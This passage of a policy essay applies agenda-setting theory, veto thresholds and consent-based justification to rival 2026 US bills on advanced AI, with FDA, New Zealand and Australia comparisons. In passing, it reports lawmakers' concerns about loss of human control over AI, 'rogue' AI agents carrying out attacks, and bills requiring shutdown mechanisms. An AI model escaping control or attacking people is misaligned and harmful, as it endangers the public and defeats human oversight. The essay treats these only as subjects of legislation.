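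| Would smaller accidents come first? | Probably not | Not reliably, but tests would reveal the danger | Yes, and the same precautions would prevent both |
| What would foreign developers do? | Stop too, or take longer than the pause to catch up | Overtake during a full stop, but not during short reviews | Cause little of the harm, or pay judgments made abroad |
| What could go wrong with the policy itself? | Little, because chips and banned methods would not build up dangerously | Little, because the agency would stay expert and resist lobbying | Little, because juries would estimate catastrophic risks fairly well |

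## How does the order of proposals affect which one replaces the status quo?

Legislators usually vote on one bill at a time rather than comparing a pause, licensing and liability side by side. When several policies would beat the status quo, whoever decides which bill comes to a vote can have more influence over the result than any voter.

### The power to propose

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of this power in 1978. An agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the status quo continues unless a majority votes for it. The model applies, for example, to local school budgets, where officials who want to spend more than most voters would like can still win a referendum if a "no" vote would leave the schools with almost nothing.

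Suppose AI laws are ranked on a scale of strictness, with the status quo at 0 and the median legislator's ideal at 4. Half of the other legislators want a law stricter than 4, and half want a milder one. Everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The median legislator and everyone with a stricter ideal then form a majority that prefers any bill between 0 and 8 to the status quo.

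A setter who wants 10 can therefore propose a bill at just under 8 and get it passed, while a setter who wants 2 can get a bill at 2. Each can truthfully tell the public that most legislators prefer the bill to doing nothing. Yet a majority would choose the bill at 2 over the one at just under 8, and a bill at 4 over either.

The setter's power depends on how far the status quo is from what the median legislator wants.

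| Status quo | Bills that would pass | Result if the setter wants 10 | Result if the setter wants 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 8 | Just under 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Between 1 and 7 | Just under 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Between 3 and 5 | Just under 5 | 3 (no bill) |

In the last row, the setter who wants 2 proposes nothing, because the status quo is already too strict for them and every bill that could pass is stricter still. A committee chair in this position never schedules a vote.

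An AI disaster would let an agenda setter who favors strict policy pass a stricter bill. If the disaster raised the median legislator's ideal to 6 while the status quo stayed at 0, any bill between 0 and 12 would pass, so a setter whose ideal is 10 could pass a bill at 10.

These results assume that legislators can't amend the bill. If they could, someone would propose 4, and no further amendment could beat it. In the House of Representatives, the majority's leaders can usually bring a bill to the floor under a rule that bars amendments. The Senate's majority leader also has ways of blocking amendments.

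### Going first and going last

Being proposed first helps a policy if the legislature stops after passing one bill, but it can hurt if the legislature returns to the subject, because the first law is then the status quo against which the next proposal is compared.

The order of proposals can change the final law even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose a mild setter who wants 2 and a strict setter who wants 10 each get one turn. If the mild setter goes first, the law moves to 2. Bills between 2 and 6 can then pass, so the strict setter moves it to just under 6. If the strict setter goes first, the law moves to just under 8, and the mild setter then lowers it to 2. Legislators who looked ahead might vote differently in the first round, but they often can't tell who will control the agenda in a few years.

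Order also matters when a legislature compares rival policies directly. In the majority cycle described earlier, the pause beats licensing, licensing beats liability, and liability beats the pause. If the chair puts two of the policies to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third policy always wins. A chair who wants liability should therefore start with the pause against licensing. If the chair instead sets one policy against the status quo and stops once it passes, the first policy proposed wins. In both cases, the winning policy would beat the status quo unanimously.

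Cycles like this are more likely when bills differ in more than one way, such as how strict they are and whether they override state laws. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in such cases, a chair who controls the order of votes can usually lead a majority to almost any result if everyone votes sincerely.

### Sixty votes and a veto

In the United States, passing a law usually takes more than a simple majority. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber.

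These requirements shrink the range of bills that can pass. If the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the mildest AI law to the one who wants the strictest, a bill that tightens the law gets 60 votes only if the 41st senator prefers it to the status quo. If that senator's ideal is 3, only bills below 6 can pass. If the president vetoes every bill, the 34th senator must also prefer the bill to the status quo. If that senator's ideal is 1, only bills below 2 can become law, even though the median senator wants 4.

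### The rival bills of 2026

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Seven proposals on advanced AI show how much the options differed.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of human control. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

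Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and enact the pause and the ban on superintelligence described earlier. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that he had declared a national emergency over AI and was still calling for both.

Republican Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a similar bill in the House. Their bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

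John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, has been negotiating a broader bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Besides the duty of care, Stan describes a government power to block the release of unsafe models, though a company could challenge the block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions.

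The FRONTIER Act succeeds the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June. As introduced in July, it would require safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would license auditors but not AI models. A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licenses and write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

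Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. It adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" because states could pass stronger protections.

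Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Under this draft, auditors would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Senate draft would instead let the government act first and leave the company to sue.

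*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) highlights the threshold in Anthropic's draft, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) contains the same two figures, so the threshold hardly distinguishes the draft from its rivals. The important differences concern who checks the companies, who can stop a release, and what happens to state laws.

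| Proposal | Main effect | Main backers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced AI | One senator from each party | Introduced; no vote |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause, then federal approval; permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Unveiled in September; no vote |
| Kennedy bill | Compulsory shutdown mechanism | Kennedy; similar House bill from Lieu and Moran | Announced in September; no vote |
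| Senate duty-of-care draft | Duty to prevent catastrophes; power to block models; overrides state laws | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No text published by mid-September; no vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, incident reports and audits; overrides some state laws | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Referred to House committees; no vote |
| SAFE AI Act | Similar duties with emergency powers; states can go further | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Draft text published on 2 December |
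| Anthropic's draft | Audits by unlicensed evaluators; blocking only through a court; overrides some state laws | Anthropic | Leaked in October; company promised to rewrite the part on state laws |

Liability also had supporters. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promised a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

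Of these backers, Thune and Cruz come closest to being agenda setters in Romer and Rosenthal's sense, because they control the Senate floor and the relevant committee. This helps explain why Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered their bill the most likely vehicle for action that year, although nobody had published its text. Hawley and Blumenthal had a finished bill but still had to write to the leadership to ask for a vote.

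### Did the reformers block each other?

Much of the disagreement among reformers concerned preemption. Industry, labour and civil society groups opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Senate talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. She published her own framework in October, on the same day as the House liability draft.

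A coalition of campaign groups also set out the minimum it would expect from a federal law in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. It demanded safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), whose president had criticised the June draft, published the letter.

But opposition from people who could stop a bill would probably have been enough on its own to preserve the status quo. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Solender reported that Johnson had signalled no action before a six-week recess that would end after the November elections. Even if every reformer had united behind one bill, they would have needed Johnson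 to schedule a vote or a majority of the House to force one. If Trump had then vetoed the bill, they would have needed 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted.

The win-win argument fails for these opponents because they don't accept that the status quo is bad. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, so a better ranking of the reforms would not have answered him.

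Congress was also short of time. Roll Call quoted John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, who cited a tight schedule and other priorities. Senator Rick Scott listed a budget and election security among the unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (quoted in Stanciuc). By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was almost gone.

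The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests that disagreement was not the main obstacle in the House. Its sponsors answered many of the objections to their June draft within seven weeks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, they dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and limited preemption to three functions. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill leaves alone state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The campaign group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the earlier preemption, now backs the bill, but the House still did not vote on it.

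This evidence has limits. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Roll Call found in September that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Because a Senate bill needed 60 votes, including some from both parties, the dispute over state laws might have stopped it even with the president's support. Most plausibly, either obstacle could have caused the deadlock, so removing the disagreement alone would not have ended it.

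Rival proposals may also have helped opponents, who can reject a mild bill by criticising a strict one when both are under discussion. Johnson argued that Congress "cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its lead over China. That objection applies to the Sanders–Casar bill but not to the FRONTIER Act, which contains no moratorium.

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' midterm victory, which Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), may change who decides which bills get a vote. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party's growing focus on AI. Lieu had already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats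 won the House. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a strict bill may still need enough votes to override a veto.

### What the first law does to its rivals

When Congress gets the chance to pass a bill, reformers will have to decide whether to accept the first one that improves on the status quo. Adopting it changes which policies the win-win argument supports, because that bill becomes the new status quo.

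In the earlier payoff table, a pause, licensing and liability all gave both parties more than they would get from no deal. Suppose they adopt licensing, which is worth 8 to party 1 and 4 to party 2. If they then switched to liability, party 1 would lose 3 units and party 2 would gain only 1. If they switched to the pause, party 1 would lose 7 units and party 2 would gain 8. Neither switch is a Pareto improvement, although both policies were Pareto improvements over no deal. If the parties had adopted the pause or liability first, switching to either rival would likewise have left one of them worse off.

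Party 2 could still pay party 1 to accept the pause, but no payment would make liability acceptable to both, because party 2 would gain less from it than party 1 would lose. A legislature that can outvote party 1 doesn't need its consent, so lock-in is strongest where many people can block a change, as in treaties and the American Congress.

A weak first law leaves more room for improvement, but it can still affect which policy comes next. Suppose the parties first adopt a disclosure law worth 2 to party 1 and 3.5 to party 2. Licensing and liability are still better than the new status quo for both parties, but the pause is not, because it is worth only 1 to party 1. The Nash product again changes with the starting point, and is now higher for liability (4.5) than for licensing (3).

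### Do weak laws lead to strong ones?

One argument for accepting a weak law is that it helps prepare for a stronger one. A government can't enforce a pause unless it knows who can develop advanced AI and where the computing power is. Requiring developers to register and report incidents starts to provide that information. Creating an office to set standards settles who would supervise companies if Congress later made the standards compulsory. Published test results and protected whistleblowers could also reveal dangers that persuade legislators to do more.

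The opposite argument is that weak laws use up political effort. Campaigners have limited time. Politicians who have just passed an AI law may say they have dealt with the problem, and companies can tell voters the same.

It is easy to overestimate how much effort supporting a weak bill takes. A campaign group that spends most of its time on a global ban loses almost nothing by publicly endorsing a disclosure bill, particularly if no stronger bill is competing for the same votes. Drafting the weak bill and lobbying for it for a year takes much more effort. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe can therefore welcome weak laws and still put most of their work into strong ones. This seems sensible, though it depends on believing that weak laws alone are unlikely to prevent extinction and that there may be little time left.

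History supports both the view that passing a weak law first helps stronger ones follow and the view that it delays them. In 1906 Congress banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but let companies sell new drugs without showing that they were safe. It began to require evidence of safety in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and evidence that drugs work in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. When the stronger laws passed, the government already had an agency that could enforce them. But in 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and stopped states from requiring a different one. It did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

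Neither case shows what would have happened without the weak law. Psychologists have studied the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and findings about individuals may not apply to Congress.

More recently, New York and Illinois each passed an AI law that went further than California's in some respect, so California's early, mild law didn't prevent stricter ones elsewhere. But these were three different legislatures, so the sequence doesn't show that a legislature that has passed a weak law will later strengthen it.

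### When holding out makes sense

A calculation shows how strong the "political effort" argument has to be. Suppose a weak law is worth 2 more than the status quo and a strong law 6 more. Reformers can accept the weak law now and perhaps replace it with the strong one later, or reject it and hope for the strong one. If *a* is the chance of getting the strong law after accepting and *r* is the chance after rejecting, accepting is worth 2 + 4*a* on average and rejecting 6*r*.

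If passing the weak law doesn't change the chance of a strong one, accepting it is better unless the strong law is certain. Holding out makes sense only if accepting the weak law would reduce that chance enough to outweigh the weak law's benefit.

| Situation | *a* | *r* | Value of accepting | Value of holding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weak law has no effect on later reform | 20% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
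| The weak law ends all hope of a strong one | 0% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| A strong law is likely if reformers wait | 20% | 60% | 2.8 | 3.6 |

If the chance of a strong law is below a third, reformers should accept the weak one, even if it permanently rules out anything better. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a weak law could prevent in the meantime, which is another reason to accept it.

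Reformers who think that only a strong law can prevent a catastrophe should give the weak law a lower value, such as 0.1 instead of 2. With that value and an *r* of 20%, they should reject the weak law if accepting it would lower the chance of a strong law to 18%. Two reformers may therefore agree that a bill beats the status quo and on what its political effects would be, but still disagree about whether to support it.

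### Preemption as lock-in

Preemption changes the calculation more than the law's weakness does. Suppose the weak federal law would override state laws worth 1.5, leaving a net benefit of only 0.5, and would lower the chance of a strong law from 20% to 5%. Accepting it is then worth about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for holding out. Without preemption, accepting it would be worth 2.2.

States can normally add protections when Congress is deadlocked, as three of them did. A broad preemptive law would also remove that option. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, which would take 60 votes in the Senate and usually the president's signature. In its letter, the coalition warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

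A supporter of preemption can answer that states may lock in bad rules too. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, points out that Congress can override clumsy or conflicting state laws if they begin to spread, while states cannot override a clumsy federal law. Congress therefore does not have to preempt the states in advance. This is a good argument for letting states go first, but it assumes that Congress would act when needed, and the deadlock of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that.

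Legislators can limit the lock-in. The preemption in the June draft would have lapsed after three years, which would have forced Congress to reconsider, though three years is a long time in AI. The FRONTIER Act reduces the scope of preemption, and the SAFE AI Act aims to leave states free to go further. A comparison of these two bills should consider both what each would do in its first year and how easily legislators could improve it later.

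### A better bill has to be attainable

Salib, a law professor, wrote his essay while the RAISE Act, passed by New York's legislature, awaited the governor's signature. He was puzzled that some writers who wanted laws against catastrophic AI risks kept opposing actual bills. They complained of vague terms, poorly resourced enforcers, and penalties too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib replied that almost any law has these faults. He argued that rejecting a bill to wait for a better one makes sense only if the critic can describe the better bill and has reason to expect Congress to offer it.

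The economist Harold Demsetz made a similar point in 1969. He criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, in which people reject an existing arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. He thought they should compare the existing arrangement with others that could really exist.

Demsetz's warning applies to both sides of the licensing debate. He criticised Kenneth Arrow for moving too quickly from the faults of free markets to the case for government action. An advocate of AI licensing makes the same mistake by comparing today's flawed rules with a licensing agency that never misses a dangerous model, and a critic makes it by comparing a real bill with a perfect one. The June poll encouraged voters to make the advocate's mistake by describing safety standards as if they would certainly work.

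As Salib forecast, Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. But New York's governor signed the RAISE Act six months after his essay, in a weaker form than the legislature had passed.

But his test is hard to apply when critics' resistance affects what is attainable. Groups that opposed the June draft got narrower preemption in July. Nat Purser, of the research group AVERI, had concerns about the June draft but called its successor the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Anthropic likewise promised to rewrite its bill's wording on state laws after safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. Those advocates were comparing it with a rival, not with the status quo. If they had supported every proposal that was better than nothing, the drafters would have had less reason to improve any of them.

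A group loses the least by opposing a policy while it is still being drafted. It can oppose a draft in June and support a better version in July, but if it helps defeat a bill in the final vote, it may wait years for another. Public Knowledge appears to have taken roughly this approach of objecting early, since it signed the coalition's letter and also backs the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't leave states entirely free to go further.

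In December, the sponsors of the two House bills each claimed theirs was the best. Trahan's office cites experts who call the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal AI safety proposal yet introduced, while a release carried by Targeted News Service calls the SAFE AI Act the "boldest, most comprehensive" legislation to date. Someone who prefers the SAFE AI Act has met the first half of Salib's test, because they can describe a better bill by pointing to its text. To justify opposing the FRONTIER Act, they would also need evidence that the SAFE AI Act could become law, or that holding out for it would improve whatever bill does.

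## What does agreement against the status quo justify?

If everybody prefers a law to what they would otherwise have, nobody can complain that the legislature has sacrificed them for someone else's benefit. That is the best reason to care about agreement against the status quo, and it holds even if such agreement cannot be used to rank rival policies.

### Consent and imposition

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made this case in an 1896 essay on taxation. He wanted public spending to resemble a voluntary purchase, in which nobody pays more for something than they think it is worth. "No one can complain", he wrote, if they get a benefit they consider at least as great as its price (quoted in Johnson 2006).

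Wicksell therefore wanted parliaments to vote on each project together with a way of sharing its cost, and to go ahead only if everyone agreed. He argued that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave every party better off (Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). He took failure to find such a division as proof that the project was not worth doing. He accepted near-unanimity as a reasonable substitute. He expected governments to do more under his rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew they would never be overcharged.

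The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), extended the argument to political decisions in general. In their view, a majority that outvotes a minority harms it, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and only unanimity guarantees that nobody is harmed in this way. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, which Econlib reproduces, also treats agreement as evidence. If an economist thinks a reform would benefit everyone, consensus supports that hypothesis and continued refusal tends to refute it.

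Suppose the public, the large developers and the startups all accept a licensing law. Their agreement gives the legislature a reason to pass it that would be missing if the law were imposed on one of them. But if all three also accept a liability law, the legislature has the same reason to pass that law.

Wicksell's procedure leaves a similar choice open. In *How "Should" Common-Access Facilities Be Financed?*, Buchanan (1971) describes an assembly that votes on a project together with each plan on a long list of ways to pay for it, and stops at the first plan to win unanimous support. He notes that many of the plans might win it. For example, suppose a licensing agency would cost 100 and be worth 60 to the public and 90 to developers. Both groups gain if the public pays any amount between 10 and 60 and developers pay the rest. If the public pays 12, it gains 48 and developers gain 2. If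 it pays 58, it gains 2 and developers gain 48. Unanimous consent justifies creating the agency, but the order of the list determines which group gets nearly all of the benefit.

Full agreement is also hard to reach, since each party can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that sensible people would agree in advance to let less than the whole group decide many questions. Parties that disagree about whether to choose a pause or licensing could likewise agree on a procedure for deciding. The losers would have consented to the procedure, though not to the result.

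### Who gains from a rule of consent

The political scientist Douglas Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), objected that a rule requiring consent favours people who already have what they want. It lets someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child needs food, because the parent has to persuade the owner, who doesn't have to persuade anybody. Rae also argued that government inaction is a choice of policy, so when people disagree about whether to act, some of them will have to live with a policy they didn't accept, whatever is decided. He cited Brian Barry, who had criticised consent rules in *Political Argument* (1965) for favouring anyone content with the status quo.

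Buchanan and Tullock's smoky factory raises the same problem as the polluter and the island. They suggest that everyone could accept a scheme that taxes the neighbours and pays the factory's owners to install cleaner equipment. But if the neighbours had started with a legal right to clean air, the owners would have had to pay them instead. Similarly, a law under which taxpayers fund the safety testing of private AI models might impose on nobody compared with the status quo, in which developers can release those models untested. Whether developers should have that freedom is a separate question.

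Buchanan accepted this consequence. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), he thought reform had to begin from the "here and now", and that reformers must be ready to compensate people who would lose by a change. A defender can say that people disagree about what a fair starting point would be, so the status quo is the only one available. Wicksell was less willing to take the starting point as given. He wrote that "there can be justice only among equals" and proposed confiscatory inheritance taxes to make people's opportunities more equal.

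Rae's objection is strongest against using a lack of consent to block a change. An advocate making the win-win argument uses consent to support a change, and the fur coat is no reason to reject a law that the coat's owner also likes. But the objection applies when legislators use breadth of support to choose between rival laws, because that favours laws, such as disclosure rules, that require little of people who do well under the status quo.

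### Rules that everyone prefers to no rule

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the most detailed account of what agreement against the status quo can justify. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2010), he asked how one person can have the authority to demand that another follow a moral rule when their values are very different. He answered that everyone subject to the rule must have reason, by their own standards, to accept it.

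Gaus's *Précis* of the book describes how to find the candidates, starting with all the possible rules on some matter, such as how people should treat one another's property.

1. Remove any rule that even one person considers worse than having no rule on the matter.
2. Remove any rule if everybody prefers some other rule to it.

Gaus called the remaining rules the optimal eligible set. People will rank them differently, and he accepted that none is better than any other from an impartial point of view.

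Gaus thought that a society could nevertheless settle on one rule from the eligible set. People gain from following the same rule as their neighbours, so a rule that many people already follow attracts more followers. Once a society had settled on a rule, he considered it uniquely justified, even though nobody had shown that it was the best candidate or chosen it through an agreed procedure.

This invented example shows how much follows from settling on a rule. Each number is a person's gain compared with having no rule.

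| | Alf | Betty |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow rule X | 10 | 2 |
| Both follow rule Y | 8 | 9 |
| They follow different rules | 0 | 0 |

Alf and Betty each prefer either rule to no rule, so both rules are eligible, but Alf prefers X and Betty prefers Y. If they have settled on X, Betty gets 2 by complying and nothing by following Y alone, so she has a reason to comply. If they had settled on Y, Alf would likewise have had a reason to comply with Y. Convergence therefore gives each of them a reason to follow the rule they have, but it can't show that they were right to settle on it.

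It also doesn't show that they should keep X. Suppose they could move to Y together, each losing 1 in the move. Alf would end up with 7 instead of 10, and Betty with 8 instead of 2. The loss from moving is a reason to keep X, but a small one here.

Kugelberg and Kugelberg (2022), in *Public justification, gender, and the family*, support this objection with a real case. Many societies expect women to provide most of the care for children and elderly parents. Having no rule about care would be terrible for nearly everyone, including the women who provide most of it, so the unequal rule passes Gaus's test. A woman who objects has to show that she would be better off with no rule, but her complaint is that a different rule would be fairer.

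Gaus anticipated part of this. He compared people who do well under a rule to shoppers who pay less for something than they would have been willing to pay, and who owe nobody the difference. He also argued that an established rule differs morally from its rivals because people can already use it to make demands that others have reason to accept. Betty can't hold Alf to rule Y while everybody follows X. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the existing rule on their own, but a weak one to someone who wants everyone to change rules together, which a legislature can bring about. Gaus himself wrote that the state can quickly move a society off an oppressive convention, though he warned that it can just as easily impose a bad one.

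### Applying the eligible set to AI laws

Gaus's theory does not transfer neatly to AI bills. He treated ordinary public policy separately from moral rules and basic rights. As Gaus (2011) explains in *A Tale of Two Sets*, the people whose agreement counts in such theories are also idealised: they reason soundly from relevant information and want to live with others on acceptable terms. Pollsters cannot assume this of respondents. A single idealised person can remove a rule from the set, whereas the win-win argument usually relies on a majority. Lister (2011) also argues that reasonable people will disagree about which laws belong in the set.

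The baseline also differs. Gaus compared rules with having no rule, whereas a new federal AI law would add to or replace state laws that some people may prefer.

Even if a pause, licensing and liability all belonged to an eligible set, convergence could not be a reason to choose one over the others until one became law. It offers more guidance on disclosure, because California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks. A developer now has good reason to write one in the form those states expect, but that doesn't make frameworks better than licences.

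In an earlier book, Gaus left the choice among eligible proposals to democratic votes. He preferred procedures that make laws hard to pass because he thought coercion always needs a special justification. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, replies that this makes no sense within the eligible set, where every proposal has already been judged better than having no law. Gaus conceded that such proposals "possess precisely the same degree of public justification". If all 100 senators preferred each of three AI bills to the status quo, a 60-vote requirement could only protect the status quo, which they all ranked last. Real senators disagree about whether a bill would improve on the status quo, so the requirement still protects those who think it would make things worse.

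### Will a broadly supported law last?

Advocates can also give practical reasons for using agreement. One is that a law with broad support will survive changes of government, which matters if companies are to invest in complying with it.

This assumes that the danger to the law is repeal. Support against the old status quo is relevant to that danger, provided that it lasts, because legislators who want to repeal a law compare it with going back. But legislators who want to replace the law compare it with a rival. In the earlier example with 100 voters, policy A had the larger majority over the status quo, but B beat A head to head. B would be the more stable law, because a large majority would want to replace A with B, while no majority would want to move from B to either alternative.

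A law may also last because a minority can block its replacement, and such lock-in is not evidence of support. Durability is an advantage only if the law stays suitable. For example, a rule that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may need revising every year or two.

### Is any acceptable option better than delay?

Another defence is that the status quo continues while people argue about which policy is best. If every proposed policy is better than the status quo, legislators should pick one and enact it.

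Suppose two policies would be worth 6 and 10 more per year than the status quo over the next ten years, but nobody knows which is which. A study would identify the better one with 80% probability. The table gives the average total value of four approaches, both for this pair and for a pair worth 9 and 10 more per year.

| Approach | Policies worth 6 and 10 | Policies worth 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
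| Adopt one at random and keep it | 80 | 95 |
| Study for one year, then adopt one | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| Study for two years, then adopt one | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Adopt one at random, study for a year, then switch if the study favours the other | 90.8 | 97.7 |

Waiting is a mistake if the policies are close in value, but if they are further apart, a year of study is worth the delay and two years is not. The defence therefore requires an assumption about how much the policies differ, because their support against the status quo does not show how far apart they are.

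Adopting one policy immediately and reviewing it later does best in both columns, but only because the calculation includes no penalty for switching. A liability statute might be easy to amend, but a licensing agency with staff, precedents and allies in industry would be harder to abolish, and researchers couldn't recover the time lost to a pause.

Urgency also gives no reason to prefer one acceptable policy to another. Buchanan and Tullock note in another chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (Econlib) that dictatorship would be the best system if all that mattered were the time and effort of reaching decisions. By the same logic, legislators who cared only about speed could choose among acceptable policies by tossing a coin.

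### Can agreement break a tie?

Perhaps agreement should count only when two policies are otherwise equally good. This is reasonable if the policies really are equal and one of them leaves fewer people worse off.

With AI policy, though, analysts will seldom know that two policies are equally good. More often, their estimates will be too rough to show which is better. Suppose licensing has an estimated net benefit of 60 and liability 50, and either figure could be wrong by 30. A legislator who calls this a tie and chooses liability for its broader support gives up 10 on average. That may be the right decision, but it values the extra support at 10 or more, and the legislator should have to defend that value. The rougher the estimates, the more often policies will look tied, and if the estimates are rough enough, legislators will make nearly every choice by breadth of support.

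If the estimate for licensing already subtracts the losses of startups that oppose it, choosing liability because those startups oppose licensing counts their losses twice. Agreement is a fair tie-breaker only if the two policies have different levels of support and there is a separate reason to care about opposition, such as the difficulty of enforcing a law that many people resent.

### New Zealand and Australia

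Legislatures can ask separately whether people want to leave the status quo and what they want in its place. New Zealand did so when it reconsidered its electoral system. Under the existing system, first-past-the-post, the candidate with the most votes in each district won the seat. In 1986, a royal commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), under which a party's share of seats depends on its share of a nationwide party vote.

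In a 1992 referendum, New Zealanders voted separately on whether to change their electoral system and on which of four systems they would prefer if it changed (Te Ara, *Voting options for the 1992 referendum on electoral systems*). The government then held a binding vote in 1993 between first-past-the-post and the winner of the second question. The figures below come from the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*.

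In November 1999, Australians voted in a single question on whether to become a republic and how to choose its president. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 Referendum*, the proposed law would have replaced the Queen and Governor-General with a president chosen by two thirds of the federal parliament. Voters could not support a republic while rejecting that method of choosing its president.

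| Vote | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1992, part A | Keep first-past-the-post, or change the voting system? | Change 84.7% |
| New Zealand, 1992, part B | Which system should replace it, if any does? | MMP 70.5%, single transferable vote 17.4%, preferential voting 6.6%, supplementary member 5.5% |
| New Zealand, 1993 | First-past-the-post or MMP? | MMP 53.9%, first-past-the-post 46.1% |
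| Australia, 1999 | Approve a republic with a president appointed by parliament? | No 54.9%, yes 45.1% |

The second question in 1992 showed which reform voters preferred, which part A could not. Because 70.5% of voters made MMP their first choice, it would have beaten each of the other three reforms head to head, and no majority cycle could have included it.

The 1993 vote turned out to be necessary too, because support for MMP was 31 points below the 84.7% that had backed change in general in 1992. The electorates were different, since turnout rose from 55% to about 85%, and both sides campaigned heavily between the votes. Some voters may also have wanted a different reform and preferred the old system to MMP. Whatever the causes, the 1992 figure greatly overstated how many people would vote for MMP itself.

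MMP has lasted despite that narrow win. In 2011, 57.8% of voters chose to keep it, according to Te Ara's *Results of the 1992 and 2011 indicative referendums*. This is another reason to doubt that a reform needs overwhelming initial support to survive.

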